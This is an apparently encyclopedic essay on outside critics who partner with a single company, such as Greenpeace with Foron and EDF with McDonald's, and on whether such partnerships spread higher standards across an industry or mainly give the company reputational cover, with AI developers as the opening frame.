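# Outside critics who work with a single AI developer, and the effect on industry standards

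## What selective engagement is and how its effects can be judged

In selective engagement, an outside body works closely with one company while keeping its distance from that company's rivals. The outside body can be a campaign group or charity (a non-governmental organisation, or NGO), a church, a university, a funder or a public agency. It counts as an outside critic if it owns no part of the company and has some standing to criticise it. In artificial intelligence, the company is usually a developer of large general-purpose models, and the one the critic works with is called the favoured developer.

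The practice is older than AI. *The Struggle for Corporate Accountability*, an article in *Development and Change*, dates to the 1990s the turn by a growing number of NGOs from confronting companies to collaborating with them. In a recent instance, Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, spoke on 25 May 2026 at the Vatican's presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. He argued, in remarks that Anthropic (2026) published, that every leading AI laboratory works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and so needs informed critics outside those incentives. Others worried that his presence would look like a papal endorsement of the company or the industry, according to National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026). The dispute is over whether close work with one company improves conduct across an industry or mainly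 improves that company's reputation.

Four developers recur in the AI cases. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds AI models and has let anyone download several of them.

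Selective engagement differs from three more familiar arrangements. In an industry-wide forum, competing companies take part together, so membership does little to raise one company's standing above another's. A paid consultant answers the client's question, and the client usually decides whether anyone else sees the answer, whereas an outside critic has its own mission and public and can in principle publish what the company would rather keep quiet. A regulator has legal power over every company in its field, and none of them can decline its attention or end the relationship. These categories can overlap, since critics sometimes take money from the companies they work with, and a public agency that has no power to compel a developer may depend on the developer's goodwill for access, much as a charity would.

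### How one partnership could raise standards everywhere

Companies often defend an existing practice by saying that nothing better would work or that it would cost too much. A critic and a willing company can test that claim. The company tries a new practice in its own products, the critic contributes expertise and checks the result, and the two publish what it cost and how well it worked. A rival that still calls the practice impossible then has to explain why its own case is different. Sometimes it can, for example because the company that tried the practice is richer or serves another part of the market. If the partners keep the details private or hold a patent, the rival learns only that another company made the practice work.

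Competition can also spread a practice. If customers, employees or investors notice it and prefer the company that has it, rivals lose business or standing and copy the practice to win it back. This is one form of diffusion, the spread of a practice from the first company that adopts it to its rivals. Anthropic's case for a "race to the top", in which one developer's higher standard pushes competitors to match or exceed it, rests largely on this process. It works only if these groups care about the practice and can tell it from an imitation. If they see only a label, rivals can most easily respond by adopting a similar label without changing what they do.

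The favoured company adopts a practice first partly because it expects credit that its rivals will not get, and it would lose that reward if the critic praised every company. But if the critic will only ever deal with one company, rivals have less reason to adopt the practice, because they cannot earn the same credit by doing so. A critic who wants the practice to spread therefore has to state publicly what a company must do to qualify, and honour those terms for any company that meets them.

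A common standard or a law can influence companies that do not care about their reputation, which demonstration and competition cannot do. The partnership produces a written procedure and a record of its use, and a standards body, a large buyer or a legislature adopts the text. Companies that would never have volunteered must then comply or lose a certificate, a contract or the right to sell. The favoured company has a reason to support this step, since it already bears the cost of the procedure and would like its competitors to bear it too. For the same reason, it may press for a rule that requires nothing beyond its existing practice.

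### How one partnership could provide cover

Reputational cover is protection from criticism or regulation that a company gains from a partnership without a matching change in its conduct. A company that improves and gets credit for improving has not received cover, because the credit is deserved.

The simplest way for a company to get cover is to use its partner's name as an endorsement. Dorothea Baur and Hans Peter Schmitz's *Corporations and NGOs* (2012) retells a Canadian case involving the grocery chain Loblaws and Pollution Probe, an NGO with a reputation as a technically competent watchdog. Loblaws, under no particular pressure from environmentalists, proposed that Pollution Probe endorse a line of "green" products. Pollution Probe was to receive 1% of sales of the products and a dollar for each green T-shirt or sweatshirt. The agreement did not provide for it to test the products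 or publish any test results. Pollution Probe stopped challenging business in public. When Greenpeace, a rival environmental group, attacked the endorsement, Pollution Probe could point to nothing in the agreement that showed it was still independent. It later adopted written criteria for any future endorsement.

Other critics may also soften, because they defer to a colleague who has seen the company from inside or hesitate to undercut one. The company can present its partner as the reasonable voice and dismiss everyone else. Baur and Schmitz draw on work by the sociologist Boris Holzer, who found that managers sort campaign groups into those a company can deal with and those whose demands they consider too radical. In Nigeria, Shell at first did not recognise its most important opponent, the Movement for the Survival of the Ogoni People, as a party to talk to, and negotiated with conservative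 local leaders who became known as the "Shell Chiefs". Companies therefore also choose their critics, and may pick one for being mild. Other critics do not always soften, however. Greenpeace attacked the Loblaws agreement, and the endorsement drew criticism that the products alone might have escaped.

A critic can also come to depend on the company for money or access, and then censor itself. Save the Children sought support from companies such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which caused no friction while the money went to work abroad. The charity then became interested in child obesity in the United States and tentatively supported local campaigns for taxes on sugary drinks, but its leaders soon decided that the subject was too controversial to continue. Baur and Schmitz acknowledge that the sponsors may never have applied direct pressure. This kind of dependence is hard to detect because a critic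 may drop a campaign without being threatened.

Finally, a partnership can help a company delay binding rules. Legislators considering a law may decide it can wait when they learn that the industry's leading company already works with a respected critic. Even a few years' delay may be valuable to the company. This effect is the hardest of the four to establish because nobody can observe the law that would otherwise have passed. Collaboration also doesn't always end the demand for regulation. *The Struggle for Corporate Accountability* describes how campaigns for legal regulation of companies were gaining support again by about 2000, after a decade in which many NGOs had preferred to cooperate.

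### Co-optation

Social scientists call the process behind much of this co-optation, the absorption of a critic into an organisation's circle so that the critic's opposition weakens. The classic account is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the American sociologist Philip Selznick. The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency charged with raising living standards in the valley's states, and it professed a "grass roots" doctrine of working through state and local institutions. To survive among the powerful interests already established there, the Authority brought some of them into its own policy-making. It got the support it needed, but in return agricultural officials with close ties to the Farm Bureau, a strong farmers' organisation, extracted concessions and altered the programme's original aims.

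Selznick distinguished two kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible place in order to look legitimate but shares little power with them. In informal co-optation, it yields real influence to people strong enough to threaten it. By the same logic, a campaign group that can organise a boycott has bargaining power and may influence the company that invites it in, while a group that can offer only its good reputation is more likely to get a seat without influence. The sociologist William Gamson later defined co-optation in similar terms, as challengers gaining access without gaining changes in policy.

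In Tennessee, however, the absorbing organisation's goals were the ones that shifted. *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and colleagues, 2015) presents a talk from half a century later in which Selznick drew a lesson from the case, warning against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organisation's positive goals. The warning applies equally to a company that invites critics in and to a critic that accepts.

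Baur and Schmitz apply the idea of co-optation to NGOs and corporations, and define it as the alignment of the NGO's interests with the company's. They trace it to three kinds of tie: sponsorship, labelling agreements like the Loblaws one, and personal connections, as when a Swiss church charity put the head of Nestlé on its board. They also explain why NGOs accept such ties. Rating bodies such as Charity Navigator had begun to score charities on overheads and other financial measures, and donors wanted results they could count. Those pressures, they argue, make an NGO more attentive to whoever funds it, including corporate partners. They cite the writer Michael Edwards, who found that 22 of 25 joint ventures between American NGOs and businesses had seen significant conflict between the mission and the demands of corporate stakeholders, and that the two most profitable ventures had strayed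 furthest from their social purpose. The sample is small, and a charity that runs a business is in a different position from a critic that advises one. Conflict can also be a sign that the NGO is still resisting co-optation.

Baur and Schmitz expect co-optation where the parties set no safeguards at the start and where the company wants a partnership that leaves its core business untouched. They are more hopeful about companies that accept the watchdog's role and will sometimes give way to it. Their example of the better attitude is an adviser at Shell who did not want the company "to get too pally with Amnesty", the human rights organisation, because closeness would destroy the independence that made Amnesty worth listening to. But Shell had also preferred the Shell Chiefs in Nigeria, so a company's stated respect for independent critics is weak evidence of how it will treat the next critic.

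One partnership can both raise industry standards and give the developer reputational cover. For example, a developer might adopt a testing practice that its rivals then copy, while the critic who helped design the practice stays silent about the developer's lobbying. The prospect of a better reputation may even persuade the company to pay for the improvement. Evidence of one effect therefore does not rule out the other.

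### What an observer can infer from a partnership

How much credit should a company get when a respected critic agrees to work with it? The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real critic. Suppose an observer thinks a company 50% likely to be sound, in the sense that its conduct matches its promises. Picture 100 such companies, 50 of them sound. A careful critic partners with 80% of the sound companies and 20% of the unsound ones, which makes 40 sound partners and 10 unsound. Of its 50 partners, 40 are sound, so news of a partnership should raise the observer's estimate to 80%. An eager critic partners with 80% of the sound companies and 60% of the unsound ones, which makes 40 and 30. Now only 40 partners in 70 are sound, and the estimate rises to just 57%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same results:

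Careful critic: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

Eager critic: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.57

The two critics accept sound companies equally often and differ only in how often they accept unsound ones. Outsiders will find this difference hard to learn unless critics disclose which companies they turned away.

The same arithmetic applies to the rivals.

| What the observer knows about the company | Careful critic | Eager critic |
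|---|---|---|
| The critic partnered with it | 80% | 57% |
| The critic examined it and declined | 20% | 33% |
| The critic never examined it | 50% | 50% |

A critic's partnership with one company should not change observers' estimate of the chance that a rival the critic never examined is sound. But observers may read the partnership as a ranking and assume that a company without a partner failed a test. With the careful critic, that error would cut their estimate for the rival from 50% to 20%. If observers cannot tell which companies the critic examined, it is reasonable to lower the estimate slightly. Suppose the careful critic has the staff to examine only ten of the 100 companies, five sound and five unsound, and partners with four of the sound ones and one of the unsound ones. Of the 95 companies left without a partner, 46 are sound, or 48%.

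The example has two limits when applied to real cases. First, it covers only selection. A critic with excellent judgement could pick out the sound companies without changing any of them. Second, the 80% figure applies only to the day the partnership began. If the company gets worse and the critic, by then dependent on it, stays, the partnership will continue to reassure people without good reason.

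### Five questions for each case

Separating the two effects requires evidence about the critic, the company, its rivals and the law. The same five questions therefore apply to each case, whether the company makes refrigerators or language models.

1. Could the critic still criticise the company, and leave? The terms of the agreement, the sources of the critic's money and its right to publish all bear on this. Actual public criticism during the partnership, or an actual departure, is better evidence than a clause that permits them.

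2. Did rivals adopt the practice? Timing alone is a poor guide, since rivals may have been responding to a new law, a cheaper technology or a campaign against them. Statements from the rivals about why they changed are useful, and so is a comparison with places or companies that the partnership could not have influenced.

3. Did conduct change, or only documents? A company can publish a policy in an afternoon. Conduct means products withdrawn, emissions cut, launches delayed or money spent that the company would otherwise have kept.

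4. What happened to other criticism? Rival critics may have fallen silent, carried on as before or, like Greenpeace in the Loblaws case, turned on the partnership itself.

5. Did binding rules follow? If they did, it matters whether the rules took over the partnership's practice, went beyond it or settled for less, and whether the favoured company worked for them or against them.

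## Greenpeace and the refrigerator maker Foron, 1992 onwards

In July 1992 the German branch of Greenpeace, best known for its protests against companies and governments, hired a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators. *Chilling with Greenpeace, From the Inside Out* (Hartman and Stafford, 2006) describes this as Greenpeace's first business partnership since its founding in 1971. Greenfreeze, as Greenpeace named the design, used neither the gases that were destroying the ozone layer nor the greenhouse gases that the chemical industry was selling to replace them. *25 years Greenfreeze* (Gschrey, Müller and Hartwig, 2018) reports that by 2018 about two thirds of the household refrigerators and freezers made each year used the same kind of coolant as Greenfreeze. That history comes from the German development agency GIZ, which had promoted the technology.

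### Why the industry had settled on HFC-134a

Refrigerator manufacturers of the period used one chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) as the coolant and another to blow the bubbles in the insulating foam. When CFCs escape, they rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, industrial countries agreed to stop using CFCs by the end of 1995.

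The chemical companies' main replacement for the coolant was HFC-134a. It contains no chlorine, so it does not damage the ozone layer, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas. One kilogram warms the climate as much as 1.2 to 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to *Competitive Implications of Environmental Regulation in the Refrigerator Industry* (van der Linde, 1994), a case study written with the US Environmental Protection Agency. *The refrigerator revolution* (Ayres) reported that DuPont alone invested half a billion dollars in CFC substitutes and expected to wait ten years or more to earn it back. Refrigerator makers had also spent heavily on new equipment.

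Hydrocarbons such as propane and isobutane were the alternative. They do not harm the ozone layer, have a negligible effect on the climate and cost little. Manufacturers had used them in refrigerators in the 1930s, before CFCs replaced them. But they are flammable, and the West German industry considered them unfit for household appliances. Nevertheless, by 1990 two scientists at the Dortmund Institute of Hygiene, Harry Rosin and Hans Preisendanz, had run laboratory refrigerators on a mixture of propane and butane.

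Hoechst, a German producer of CFCs, accused Greenpeace of endangering babies in poor countries, where clinics had to keep vaccines cold. Matsumoto (2007), in *Manufacturer decision-making factors and the role of environmental NGOs*, traces Greenpeace's search for a substitute for CFCs to that accusation. Greenpeace offered the Dortmund mixture to every West German refrigerator maker, and all of them turned it down.

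### Ten prototypes and 65,000 orders

The company that accepted was DKK Scharfenstein, later renamed Foron. In November 1989 it had 5,345 employees and sold more than a million appliances a year. After reunification its customers switched to western brands, and in 1991 it lost 70 million Deutschmarks (DM) on sales of DM 71 million. These figures come from Wölfel's *Eine ökologische Innovation aus dem Erzgebirge*, a history that draws on the company's archives and is the best check on Greenpeace's version of events.

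Two old-fashioned features of the factory turned out to be useful. It still insulated its refrigerators with polystyrene, which contained no CFCs but which western makers had abandoned as inferior. Greenpeace noticed the polystyrene at a trade fair in Cologne in February 1991. The company also still made its own compressors, so its engineers could test a new coolant without having to persuade a supplier. They needed ten months, whereas the industry had spent about five years and roughly DM 100 million on HFC-134a.

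In June 1992 Bosch pulled out of talks to buy the company, and the Treuhand, the agency privatising East German state firms, prepared to liquidate it. Greenpeace then signed a contract for ten prototypes for DM 26,000 (about $17,000) and called a joint press conference for 16 July. The Treuhand ordered the company to cancel it. The company's managing director, Eberhard Günther, replied that he would tell the journalists that the Treuhand had banned the event and then resign in front of them. A Treuhand official flew in by helicopter and, after several hours of argument, promised to support the project.

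Greenpeace next took a prototype on tour and collected advance orders. Wölfel counts about 65,000 in four weeks, and *The Greenfreeze revolution* (1993), in the magazine Down To Earth, gives the same number. *Greenfreeze* (Lohbeck, 2004), a chronology by the man who led the campaign, reports 70,000 "sales contracts from the German public" in three weeks. Wölfel attributes a large share of the orders to the mail-order firm Neckermann, which ordered 20,000 refrigerators on 13 August with an option on 50,000 more. According to Matsumoto, Greenpeace had asked for orders on the condition that the refrigerator stayed under a set price and reached the shops within a year. The demand was real, but not quite as spontaneous or as public as Greenpeace described it.

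Greenpeace spent about DM 126,000 on the prototypes and the tour. The Treuhand provided DM 5 million to prepare the design for mass production, and when private investors bought the company that November, the Treuhand agreed to cover future losses with DM 75 million in grants. Without the press conference, the company would probably not have survived to receive the Treuhand's money.

### From warnings to conversion

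On 15 July 1992, the day before the press conference, Germany's refrigerator makers pledged to convert 10% of their production to CFC-free technology by the end of 1993. They had told politicians and the public that they would move to HFC-134a. When Greenfreeze appeared, the established brands sent dealers a leaflet warning that the new refrigerator might explode. They also called it a waste of electricity. Early prototypes did use slightly more power than ordinary models, but by August the engineers had cut consumption by about 10%. Safety tests commissioned by the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection body, found no danger in normal use.

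The resistance lasted about seven months. In February 1993 Bosch-Siemens and Liebherr showed their own hydrocarbon refrigerators at the Cologne fair, a month before Foron's first production model left the assembly line on 15 March. In April the makers raised their pledge from 10% to 75% and promised to stop using CFCs entirely by mid-1994. Foron sold 100,000 Greenfreezes between March and September, and by 1994 most German manufacturers had switched to hydrocarbons.

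European companies adopted the technology more slowly than Greenpeace says on its website, where it writes that almost all of them had done so within a year. Van der Linde found in early 1994 that most refrigerator makers in the world were still working on HFC-134a, with Germany the only exception. Wölfel's account suggests that western Europe as a whole had converted by about 1997. The larger companies used a hydrocarbon coolant, as Foron did, but made their foam with cyclopentane, another hydrocarbon, instead of going back to polystyrene.

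### Beyond Germany

In developing countries, the choice of coolant depended partly on who paid for new factory equipment. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid for such equipment, and the World Bank was the largest agency spending its money. In October 1993, after German representatives intervened, a World Bank committee decided the Fund could pay for conversions to hydrocarbons as well as to HFC-134a. The following year the Fund approved its first hydrocarbon project, at the Chinese manufacturer Haier, with Liebherr as technical partner. Lohbeck dates Greenfreeze production at Haier and its rival Kelon, China's two largest refrigerator makers, to 1997.

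Adoption elsewhere was uneven, and company announcements are a poor measure of it. Whirlpool said in September 1997 that it would switch to hydrocarbons in Argentina, but in Lohbeck's chronology South America's first Greenfreeze refrigerators appear only in 2003. Japanese manufacturers saw the technology at a Greenpeace exhibition in 1993 but did not start selling refrigerators that used it until 2002.

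The United States took longer still. Van der Linde blamed strict liability law and inflexible safety rules, which kept American makers away from a coolant with even a slight risk of explosion. He also found that customers applied less pressure, and noted the claim that hydrocarbons held little appeal for the industry because nobody could patent them. According to the blog post *greenpeaces greenfreeze* (2011), General Electric announced in October 2008, sixteen years after the first prototype, that it intended to sell a hydrocarbon refrigerator in the United States.

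### Why rivals could copy it

Anyone could buy a Greenfreeze and take it apart, as Toshiba's engineers did with an imported Foron model. Outsiders could therefore check the central claim, that the refrigerator contained no CFCs or HFCs, without relying on Foron or Greenpeace, and another company could imitate the label only by changing its product.

The technology was also unpatented, so other companies could copy it for free. Greenpeace takes credit for making it "open source", and in 1997 received a United Nations award for Greenfreeze. But according to Wölfel, there was no patent because neither the coolant mixture nor the polystyrene was Foron's invention. A company with a patentable idea might not have let others copy it for free.

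Van der Linde estimates that refrigerators with hydrocarbons and refrigerators with HFC-134a each cost 5% to 8% more than the old CFC models, so cost didn't stop manufacturers from choosing hydrocarbons. The advance orders gave rivals evidence that customers wanted the hydrocarbon version. Wölfel considers Neckermann's order the decisive signal to competitors that Greenfreeze was more than a niche product for environmentalists. The treaty also obliged every manufacturer to give up CFCs within a few years, so they all had to change their factories anyway.

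Even so, the larger companies had trouble getting suitable compressors. They bought them from outside suppliers, which had only just developed a range for HFC-134a. Bosch-Siemens had to pressure German compressor makers before they would supply a range for hydrocarbons.

### Would regulation have produced the change anyway?

German law banned CFCs after 1994, a year before the treaty deadline, so the country's manufacturers had to change their refrigerators whether or not Greenpeace found a partner. The ban explains why they gave up CFCs but not why they chose hydrocarbons, since HFC-134a would also have satisfied the law. American and Japanese manufacturers, who faced the same treaty, chose HFC-134a. If anything, Germany's earlier deadline should have favoured HFC-134a, because it was already on the market.

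In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency and some 25 electricity companies ran something close to an official alternative to the Greenpeace campaign, a $30 million contest for an efficient CFC-free refrigerator. Environmental merit beyond the absence of CFCs counted for only 3% of the possible score. Only firms with large factories and strong distribution could enter, so a company in Foron's position would have struggled to qualify. Van der Linde judged that the contest produced no real environmental innovation.

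The best evidence comes from the companies that converted. Matsumoto interviewed Bosch and Liebherr, and both named Greenpeace's public campaign, market pressure and Foron's product as major reasons for their decision. Both had changed from CFCs to HFC-134a only six months earlier, and they switched again knowing they would not recover what they had spent. Matsumoto's past as a Greenpeace campaigner is a reason for some caution, but a company that only wanted to comply with the CFC ban did not need to pay for a second conversion.

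Other differences between the countries confound the comparison. German buyers cared unusually strongly about the environment, and Japanese refrigerators had automatic defrosters with more electrical parts that could ignite a leak. Greenpeace was also popular in Germany and disliked in Japan, where its campaign against whaling had hurt its reputation. The German evidence also can't separate the effect of the partnership from that of the protests, because Greenpeace was publicly attacking Foron's competitors while it promoted Foron.

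In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol listed HFCs among the greenhouse gases that countries had to control. Staff at the Japanese manufacturer Matsushita told Matsumoto that without the protocol they would probably have stayed with HFC-134a. Regulation might therefore have made hydrocarbons the standard eventually, even without Greenfreeze. But Matsushita had begun its own research soon after the German launch, and its staff credited Greenpeace's campaign with bringing sales forward by eight years. This suggests that the partnership and the campaign around it sped up the change by perhaps a decade.

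### What became of Foron

In May 1993 Foron won the first German Environmental Prize, and it expected 1994 to bring its first profit since privatisation. Competitors were already claiming the credit. Liebherr advertised the world's first complete CFC-free range, and Bosch-Siemens said it had led the way. Foron had paid for the early research and the mistakes, and it could no longer earn that money back once larger companies sold similar refrigerators. It went bankrupt, and the factory closed for good in March 2002.

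Copying was only part of the reason Foron failed. Its production was already expensive, its capital thin and its sales operation weak before it met Greenpeace, and without the press conference it would probably have been liquidated ten years earlier. Still, a critic who wants a practice to spread is working to remove its partner's advantage. A healthy company can foresee this and may refuse, or ask for a patent or an exclusive arrangement to keep rivals out. Wölfel doubts that even Foron would have taken the risk if it had not been threatened with closure. The companies most willing to go first may be the ones with the least to lose, and they are poorly placed to survive once rivals adopt the practice. A company that follows quickly can do better. Favourable press coverage of Liebherr's conversion helped it gain a large market share.

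### The five questions

Greenpeace was free to criticise Foron and to leave. It had paid the company, whereas in the Loblaws agreement the company was to pay the critic. On the day Foron launched the refrigerator, Greenpeace held a press conference to announce that they would stop working together. But despite its independence, Greenpeace did not scrutinise the company closely at first. Its staff met Foron's technicians ten or twelve times without visiting the production line, and investigated the plant only at the height of the campaign. They found what Hartman and Stafford call "every sort of environmental problem", and helped to find a consultant to clean it up. Until then, the endorsement of Foron's product had given it some reputational cover by making the whole company look cleaner than it was.

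Rivals promised to adopt the practice and changed their factories to do so. Gschrey and colleagues estimate that by 2018 hydrocarbon refrigerators had avoided emissions equal to about 62 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with the same number of refrigerators using HFC-134a. The benefit to the ozone layer was much smaller, because HFC-134a does not deplete ozone either.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the deal came from inside Greenpeace, where international campaigners at first saw it as a sellout to business. Greenpeace kept attacking companies, including those it worked with. It helped Unilever adopt hydrocarbon freezers while protesting the company's use of genetically modified food, and before the Sydney Olympics in 2000 it campaigned against Coca-Cola until the company promised to phase out HFCs in its refrigeration equipment.

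Binding rules on CFCs were already in place before the partnership, but rules favouring hydrocarbons followed it, beginning in 1993 with a European standard that allowed them in household refrigerators. The European Commission later denied its environmental label to refrigerators cooled with HFCs, and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol eventually brought HFCs under control worldwide. A working product made such rules easier to defend, though the Kyoto and Kigali agreements covered far more than refrigerators and had many other causes. Greenpeace and the German government, not Foron, lobbied internationally for hydrocarbons.

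## Environmental groups and large US companies: McDonald's and the statistical record

Two years before Greenpeace ordered its ten refrigerators, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) began working with McDonald's on its waste. EDF, a Washington group of lawyers, scientists and economists, had approached the company in 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mac Attack on Solid Waste*. CBSM's *McDonald's Waste Reduction Task Force* dates the start of their joint task force to 1 August 1990. McDonald's had more than 11,000 restaurants and, unlike Foron, was in no danger of closing. Environmentalists had made its foam "clamshell" burger box a symbol of the throwaway society.

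Many large American companies later made similar agreements, enough for researchers to study them statistically. These studies can show what usually happens to a company's other critics after one critic becomes its partner.

### McDonald's gives up the foam box

McDonald's agreement with EDF was almost the reverse of the one between Loblaws and Pollution Probe. The Los Angeles Times' *McDonald’s to Do Away With Foam Packages* reported that EDF took no money and that McDonald's could not use EDF's name for promotion. McDonald's did not promise to follow EDF's advice. The two had not agreed to issue a joint report, so EDF was free to disagree in public.

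McDonald's and EDF disagreed within three months. In October 1990 McDonald's told EDF that it planned to extend its foam recycling programme to every restaurant. EDF, which had long preferred paper, argued against the plan in meetings and by phone. Shelby Yastrow, who ran environmental affairs at McDonald's, said the deciding argument was that paper would cut the bulk of the packaging by 90%. Recycling could not match that reduction, because customers took 60% of the packages out of the restaurant. EDF also told the company how other environmentalists would react. At the start of November, McDonald's announced that it would phase out foam, beginning with products that used 75% of its foam containers.

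The environmental benefit of McDonald's switch away from foam was open to dispute. Defenders of foam pointed out that making it didn't require cutting down trees. Ed Rensi, the president of McDonald's US operations, said that some scientific studies had found foam environmentally sound and that the company was switching because customers didn't feel good about foam.

The task force had meant only to recommend options, but its April 1991 report presented a company policy and an action plan that were already in effect. The plan contained 42 initiatives and tests, and McDonald's began to require recycled materials from its suppliers. A lawyer read out the report at a later trial, transcribed in McSpotlight's *Day 008* (1994).

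On the partnership's tenth anniversary, the Environmental Defense Fund credited it with eliminating 150,000 tons of packaging and recycling more than a million tons of cardboard, and said that restaurant waste had fallen by 30%. The Roanoke Times reported in 1991 that McDonald's was sending 2 million pounds of garbage a day to American landfills and incinerators, or about 3.65 million tons over ten years. Measured against that rough baseline, the packaging cut equaled about 4% and the cardboard recycling about 27%. Most of the improvement came from recycling suppliers' delivery boxes, and very little from the redesigned packaging that made the partnership famous.

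McDonald's also kept some of its foam. Twenty-seven years later As You Sow, which campaigns through shareholder votes, was still pressing the company to stop using it entirely, according to Packaging World's *As You Sow puts pressure on McDonald’s to eliminate EPS*. The same article cites EDF's estimate that the packaging changes had saved McDonald's $6 million a year, so the company had a financial reason to make at least some of them.

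### Who deserved the credit

Other campaigners had been campaigning against the foam box for years. On 1 August 1987, exactly three years before the task force began, Vermonters Organized for Cleanup launched what became known as the McToxics campaign, which the Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste later coordinated nationally. Students, churches and local activists picketed restaurants and fought for local bans on foam, as McSpotlight's *The McToxics Victory* recounts.

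When The New York Times credited EDF with the company's decision, Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *McDonalds Caves In to Pressure from Kids* called the newspaper "entirely misinformed". CHEJ, as the Clearinghouse is now called, complains that McDonald's gave EDF all the credit and recalls that young campaigners were angry with EDF for not sharing it. The ban on using EDF's name in promotion did little to prevent this, because the press publicised the partnership for free. McDonald's could end a long campaign against it while appearing to have taken expert advice, and the groups that had organised the pickets gained no standing from the result.

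Legislators also put pressure on McDonald's. The Los Angeles Times (1988) described foam bans spreading from Suffolk County, on Long Island, and quoted an executive at Mobil, a foam maker, who feared that each new ban would help campaigners win the next. Mobil was paying for newspaper advertisements against such laws. McDonald's therefore had reasons to abandon foam before it met EDF, although as late as October 1990 it still intended to recycle the boxes instead. The pickets and bans probably made the company want a solution, and EDF's arguments led it to choose paper that autumn.

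It is much less clear whether other restaurant chains followed. EBSCO's *McToxics Campaign Begins* credits the agreement with setting a precedent. But local bans applied to every chain, so even a general move to paper would not show that rivals were copying McDonald's. Such partnerships did spread. Starbucks, for example, worked with the Alliance for Environmental Innovation on the waste from double-cupping hot coffee, and adopted the corrugated paper sleeve.

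### Which companies find partners

Kate Odziemkowska, a management scholar at the University of Toronto, assembled the records behind the main statistical studies. She told Reischauer, in *Interview with Responsible Research Paper Award Winner*, that the work took nearly four years and more than 160,000 news reports, press releases and other documents. Software could not classify the documents accurately enough, so research assistants read them, and she then read every one in which they found an interaction. The data cover 500 large US companies and 136 environmental groups from 1988 to 2012. Rotman Insights Hub's *Friend or foe?* reports more than 1,800 clashes and 357 partnerships.

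Odziemkowska defines a partnership as an agreement in which both sides commit resources and work together towards an outcome that matters to each, which excludes donations and the licensing of a group's logo. Her results therefore apply to agreements like the one at McDonald's but not to endorsement deals like the one at Loblaws, where the danger of reputational cover is greatest. They also leave out any partnership that the two sides kept secret.

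*The Allies Of Others*, Odziemkowska's doctoral dissertation (2019), uses an earlier version of the data, covering 300 companies and 118 groups. Partnerships were much more common among companies that groups had attacked. Of those 118 companies, 54 had a partnership, compared with at most nine of the other 182. Part of this difference arises because large, well-known companies attract both protesters and partners. Yet Exxon Mobil, Monsanto and Chevron faced more attacks than almost any other company, and none of them was among the 16 companies with the most partnerships. Coca-Cola had the most, with 18, while McDonald's had nine. Only 28 of the 118 groups ever formed a partnership.

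Odziemkowska (2022), in *Frenemies*, attributes the pattern to the different audiences each side must satisfy. A company that campaigners have just attacked wants a partner to repair its reputation. For an environmental group, that is the worst time to accept, because its allies are fighting the same company and may accuse it of selling out. One executive told her that when his company went looking for a partner, "no one wanted to work with us". Groups whose supporters or fellow campaigners defined themselves by their opposition to business tended to hold back from partnerships. Groups that cooperated with such campaigners, through joint campaigns or shared board members, found it easier to partner with companies.

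In the dissertation, Odziemkowska measured this by counting the ties between groups that had worked with companies and groups that only confronted them, and comparing the count with what would be expected by chance. Where the two kinds of groups had few ties, companies under attack struggled to find partners. These companies did better if they had a record of conceding to shareholder proposals on social and environmental issues, which suggests that groups were trying to avoid companies that only wanted protection from criticism.

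Companies that campaigners attack may differ from others in ways that also affect whether they find partners. To deal with this, Odziemkowska used lawsuits by the Environmental Protection Agency as an outside source of variation in attacks, and extreme weather in a company's home city as an outside source of variation in its responsiveness. Such a variable, called an instrument, works only if it affects the outcome solely through the channel under study. The weather is a plausible instrument, but the lawsuits are more doubtful, since a company that the government is suing may look for a respected partner even if no campaigner has attacked it.

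### What happens to the other critics

In *Ripple effects*, Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024) examined 136 environmental groups and 600 US companies to see whether a partnership between a group and a company affects other groups. After a partnership, the other groups mounted fewer protests, boycotts, lawsuits and other hostile actions, which researchers call contention, against the company. Criticism from others, including the media, also fell.

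The main obstacle to such a finding is that companies and groups choose each other, which can bias the result in either direction. If companies that expect trouble hurry to find partners, partnerships will seem to attract protest. If groups prefer companies that are already improving, partnerships will seem to cause a decline in protest that would have happened anyway. Odziemkowska and McDonnell addressed this by using differences in companies' and groups' willingness to collaborate that were unrelated to contention. Suppose campaigners attack two companies equally often, and one becomes readier to work with outsiders for an unrelated reason. If that company then forms more partnerships and faces fewer protests, the partnerships are the likelier cause. This conclusion depends on the reason being unrelated to contention, which no statistical test can fully establish.

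Two kinds of partner reduced contention most. The first was a group with many connections in the movement and a motive to pass on good news about the company. The second was a group known for confrontation that other campaigners regarded as authentic. A partnership with this second kind of group was a public signal that could spread without personal contacts.

Other campaigners have good reason to give weight to a confrontational partner, because such a group risks its standing with its own supporters if it vouches for a bad company. It resembles the careful critic in the earlier arithmetic, whose acceptance is strong evidence. A well-connected partner is more worrying because, once it has tied its reputation to a company, it has a motive to praise that company whether or not the company deserves it, and its contacts may be unable to check what it tells them.

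The finding is an average, and some partnerships provoke attacks, as the Loblaws deal did. It also measures the number of attacks but not where campaigners went instead. If they turned to the company's rivals, the partnership may have increased pressure on the rest of the industry.

### After Deepwater Horizon

In 2010, explosions on Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig BP was operating in the Gulf of Mexico, caused the largest accidental marine oil spill in history. Several environmental groups were working with oil and gas companies at the time. *Bad Company* (McDonnell, Odziemkowska and Pontikes, 2021) used the disaster to measure how a partnership can harm the critic.

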